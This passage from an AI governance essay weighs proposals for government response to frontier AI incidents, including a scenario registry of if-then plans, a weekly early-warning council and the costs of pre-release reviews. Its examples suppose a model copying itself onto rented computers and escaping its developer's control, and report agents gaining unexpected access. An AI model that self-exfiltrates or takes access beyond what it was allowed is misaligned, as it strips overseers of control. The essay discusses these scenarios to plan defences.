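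Their proposals would do much more to help governments notice problems and decide how to respond than to help them act. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its critics or opponents. They cite a dispute in which America's Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. That is a good reason for caution, but an agency with excellent information and no power to stop a dangerous system immediately can only ask the company to do it. A legislature could compromise, for example by allowing the agency to suspend one system for 72 hours and requiring a judge to approve any extension.

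### Is the burden on innovation negligible?

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. It would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. In their comments on the proposal, the companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea.

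Some supporters of free markets also favor this kind of rule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, though Howell, a fellow at the same think tank, is wary of risk management. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment.

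But Winter and Bullock concede in the same essay that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reporting, that badly designed reporting rules could harm innovation, and that overly broad whistleblower protection might help employees leave with trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies also see a drawback to revealing how they work.

Reviews before release can be more burdensome because they take time. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June 2026 executive order that provides for a 30-day government review of frontier models before release. A draft had proposed 90 days, and Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected. Companies competing to release the best model evidently consider a three-month delay significant.

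The claim is plausible for short reports and whistleblower protection, doubtful for audits, and probably wrong for long reviews. Nobody seems to have measured the costs. California could start by asking developers how many hours they spent complying with SB 53 in its first year and checking a sample of the answers.

### A registry of if-then plans

Even well-prepared organisations can delay one another. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers. The lab waits for the cloud provider to confirm that the copy is real, the provider waits for a government order, and officials wait for the lab's assessment. If each organisation needs two days for its work, working at the same time instead of one after another would shorten the response from six days to two. If losses double every two days, that would cut them to a quarter.

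Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that labs' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and assume that prevention will work. The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would operate as follows:

1. An independent panel chooses a set of scenarios.
2. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan in a standard form. It states what would make them act, what they would do, and what money or staff they have set aside.
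3. A public authority compares the plans, looking for gaps and clashes.
4. Drills and real incidents show what needs changing, and the panel updates the scenarios.

In the example above, the authority would see that everyone was waiting for someone else. The three organisations could then agree that the provider will suspend the copy as soon as the lab calls.

Without outside incentives, companies have good reasons not to file useful plans. Keeping a clear promise to shut down a product is expensive and mostly benefits other people. Vague plans also leave a company more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors. Mengesha would reward good plans with access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

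Mengesha gives experimental evidence that uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In games that imitate climate negotiations, players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they don't know exactly how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. AI companies could benefit from showing each other their plans, because each would have a clearer idea of what the others will do, but they still wouldn't know where the danger begins.

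Nobody has tried the registry, and its plans would cover only scenarios that the panel had thought of. Some of their content, including the phone numbers, the division of responsibilities and the authority to suspend a customer's account, would also be useful in other crises. The plans would be less useful if officials treated them as a script and wasted a day deciding which scenario they were in.

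### Why not wait for the first disaster?

Many people who work on AI policy expect a shocking but survivable accident to persuade governments to act. Leicht thinks this is a bad bet and compares it to France's Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border. Alarmed by the rise of Nazi Germany, the French hurried to finish the line, but the German army went around it through the Ardennes in 1940.

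He gives several reasons why a useful warning may never arrive:

- Near misses rarely make the news, so policy may not change if disasters become more likely without becoming visible.
- Good safeguards may stop amateurs and leave only determined attackers, in which case the first successful attack could be enormous.
- Investigators may take months or years to discover that AI was involved, by which time politicians have moved on.
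- The first scandal may concern a lesser problem, such as a deepfake that causes a brief market panic, and lead to laws that are no help with the larger ones.

Leicht also suspects that the first shock will affect politics the most, because parties will have chosen their positions before the next one. That is speculative, since countries have often kept changing their laws after successive accidents.

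Disasters sometimes produce good rules. After the Titanic sank in 1912, governments agreed that ships should carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board. But in 1915 the Eastland, an unstable passenger steamer, rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. Its owners had recently added lifeboats and rafts, and the extra weight probably contributed. So Leicht is right that people can learn too narrow a lesson, although more lifeboats were a good idea for most ships.

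His point about near misses now looks too pessimistic. The Treasury secretary summoned bank leaders to discuss Claude Mythos Preview although it had done no public damage. The accord's controls on unexpected access followed a summer in which AI agents had gained such access, and those incidents may have prompted the controls. But urgent meetings and voluntary promises fall well short of the laws that some people hope a warning will produce.

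### A weekly early-warning council

Easterly wants the American government to take near misses seriously, and proposes a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the labs and senior intelligence and security officials. The council would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of foreign models. It would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation and what to do in case it is true.

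Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the remaining unknowns, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more tests or start an emergency response. Easterly thinks this would need no new agency or law. She bases the proposal partly on a group she set up at CISA, in which competing companies shared information about cyber threats. She admits that the group lacked a regular schedule and a clear route to decisions.

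She compares the position to the summer of 2001, when American intelligence agencies had many separate clues about the 11 September attacks and nobody put them together. It is easier to pick out the right clues afterwards, as she recognises, and a council would have to deal with many wrong ones. Suppose it considers 20 signals a week, or 1,040 a year, and two of them point to real disasters. If it correctly raises the alarm about 90% of the real ones and wrongly raises it about 5% of the others:

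Real alarms: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

False alarms: 1,038 × 0.05 ≈ 52

Only about one alarm in 30 would be real. The council could still be well worth having if it usually responded with a small step, such as asking a lab to run another test or check its logs. If it shut something down after every alarm, officials would soon ignore it. Asking for the most dangerous plausible story could make this worse, because a frightening story often seems more likely than it is.

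The labs' leaders would know the most, but they would also have an interest in playing down their own incidents and playing up their rivals'. Officials could check the leaders' accounts against reports from whistleblowers and embedded evaluators. Because the council would look mainly at events, it would probably miss gradual harms unless it also received the results of long-term surveys.

### Responding to known and unforeseen harms

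Governments can respond most reliably to problems they already know about and understand. If criminals use cloned voices to steal from bank customers, the police already have a law to enforce, banks know which payments to freeze, and customers know whom to call. For such problems, governments mostly need enough staff and up-to-date contacts.

If-then plans help most with known unknowns, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, because officials can decide in advance what to look for and who will act. A plan may be wrong about the details, but officials won't have to spend the start of a crisis deciding who is in charge.

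When a harm is unforeseen, people lose time at every step. The first reports fit no category, experts disagree about the cause, and lawyers aren't sure which powers apply. General capacity can shorten each of these delays. Using the earlier example, in which losses are $1 million on day 3 and double every two days, the results might look like this:

| | Days to notice | Days to decide | Days to act | Losses by then |
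|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1 million |
| Known unknown, with a plan | 2 | 3 | 2 | $4 million |
| Unforeseen harm, little general capacity | 6 | 6 | 3 | $64 million |
| Unforeseen harm, good general capacity | 4 | 3 | 2 | $8 million |

The times are invented, but they show why general capacity could be worth paying for even if governments always respond more slowly to unforeseen harms than to familiar ones. In this example, the capacity saves six days and $56 million. But if the harm became irreversible on day 8, the better-prepared government would still be a day too late.
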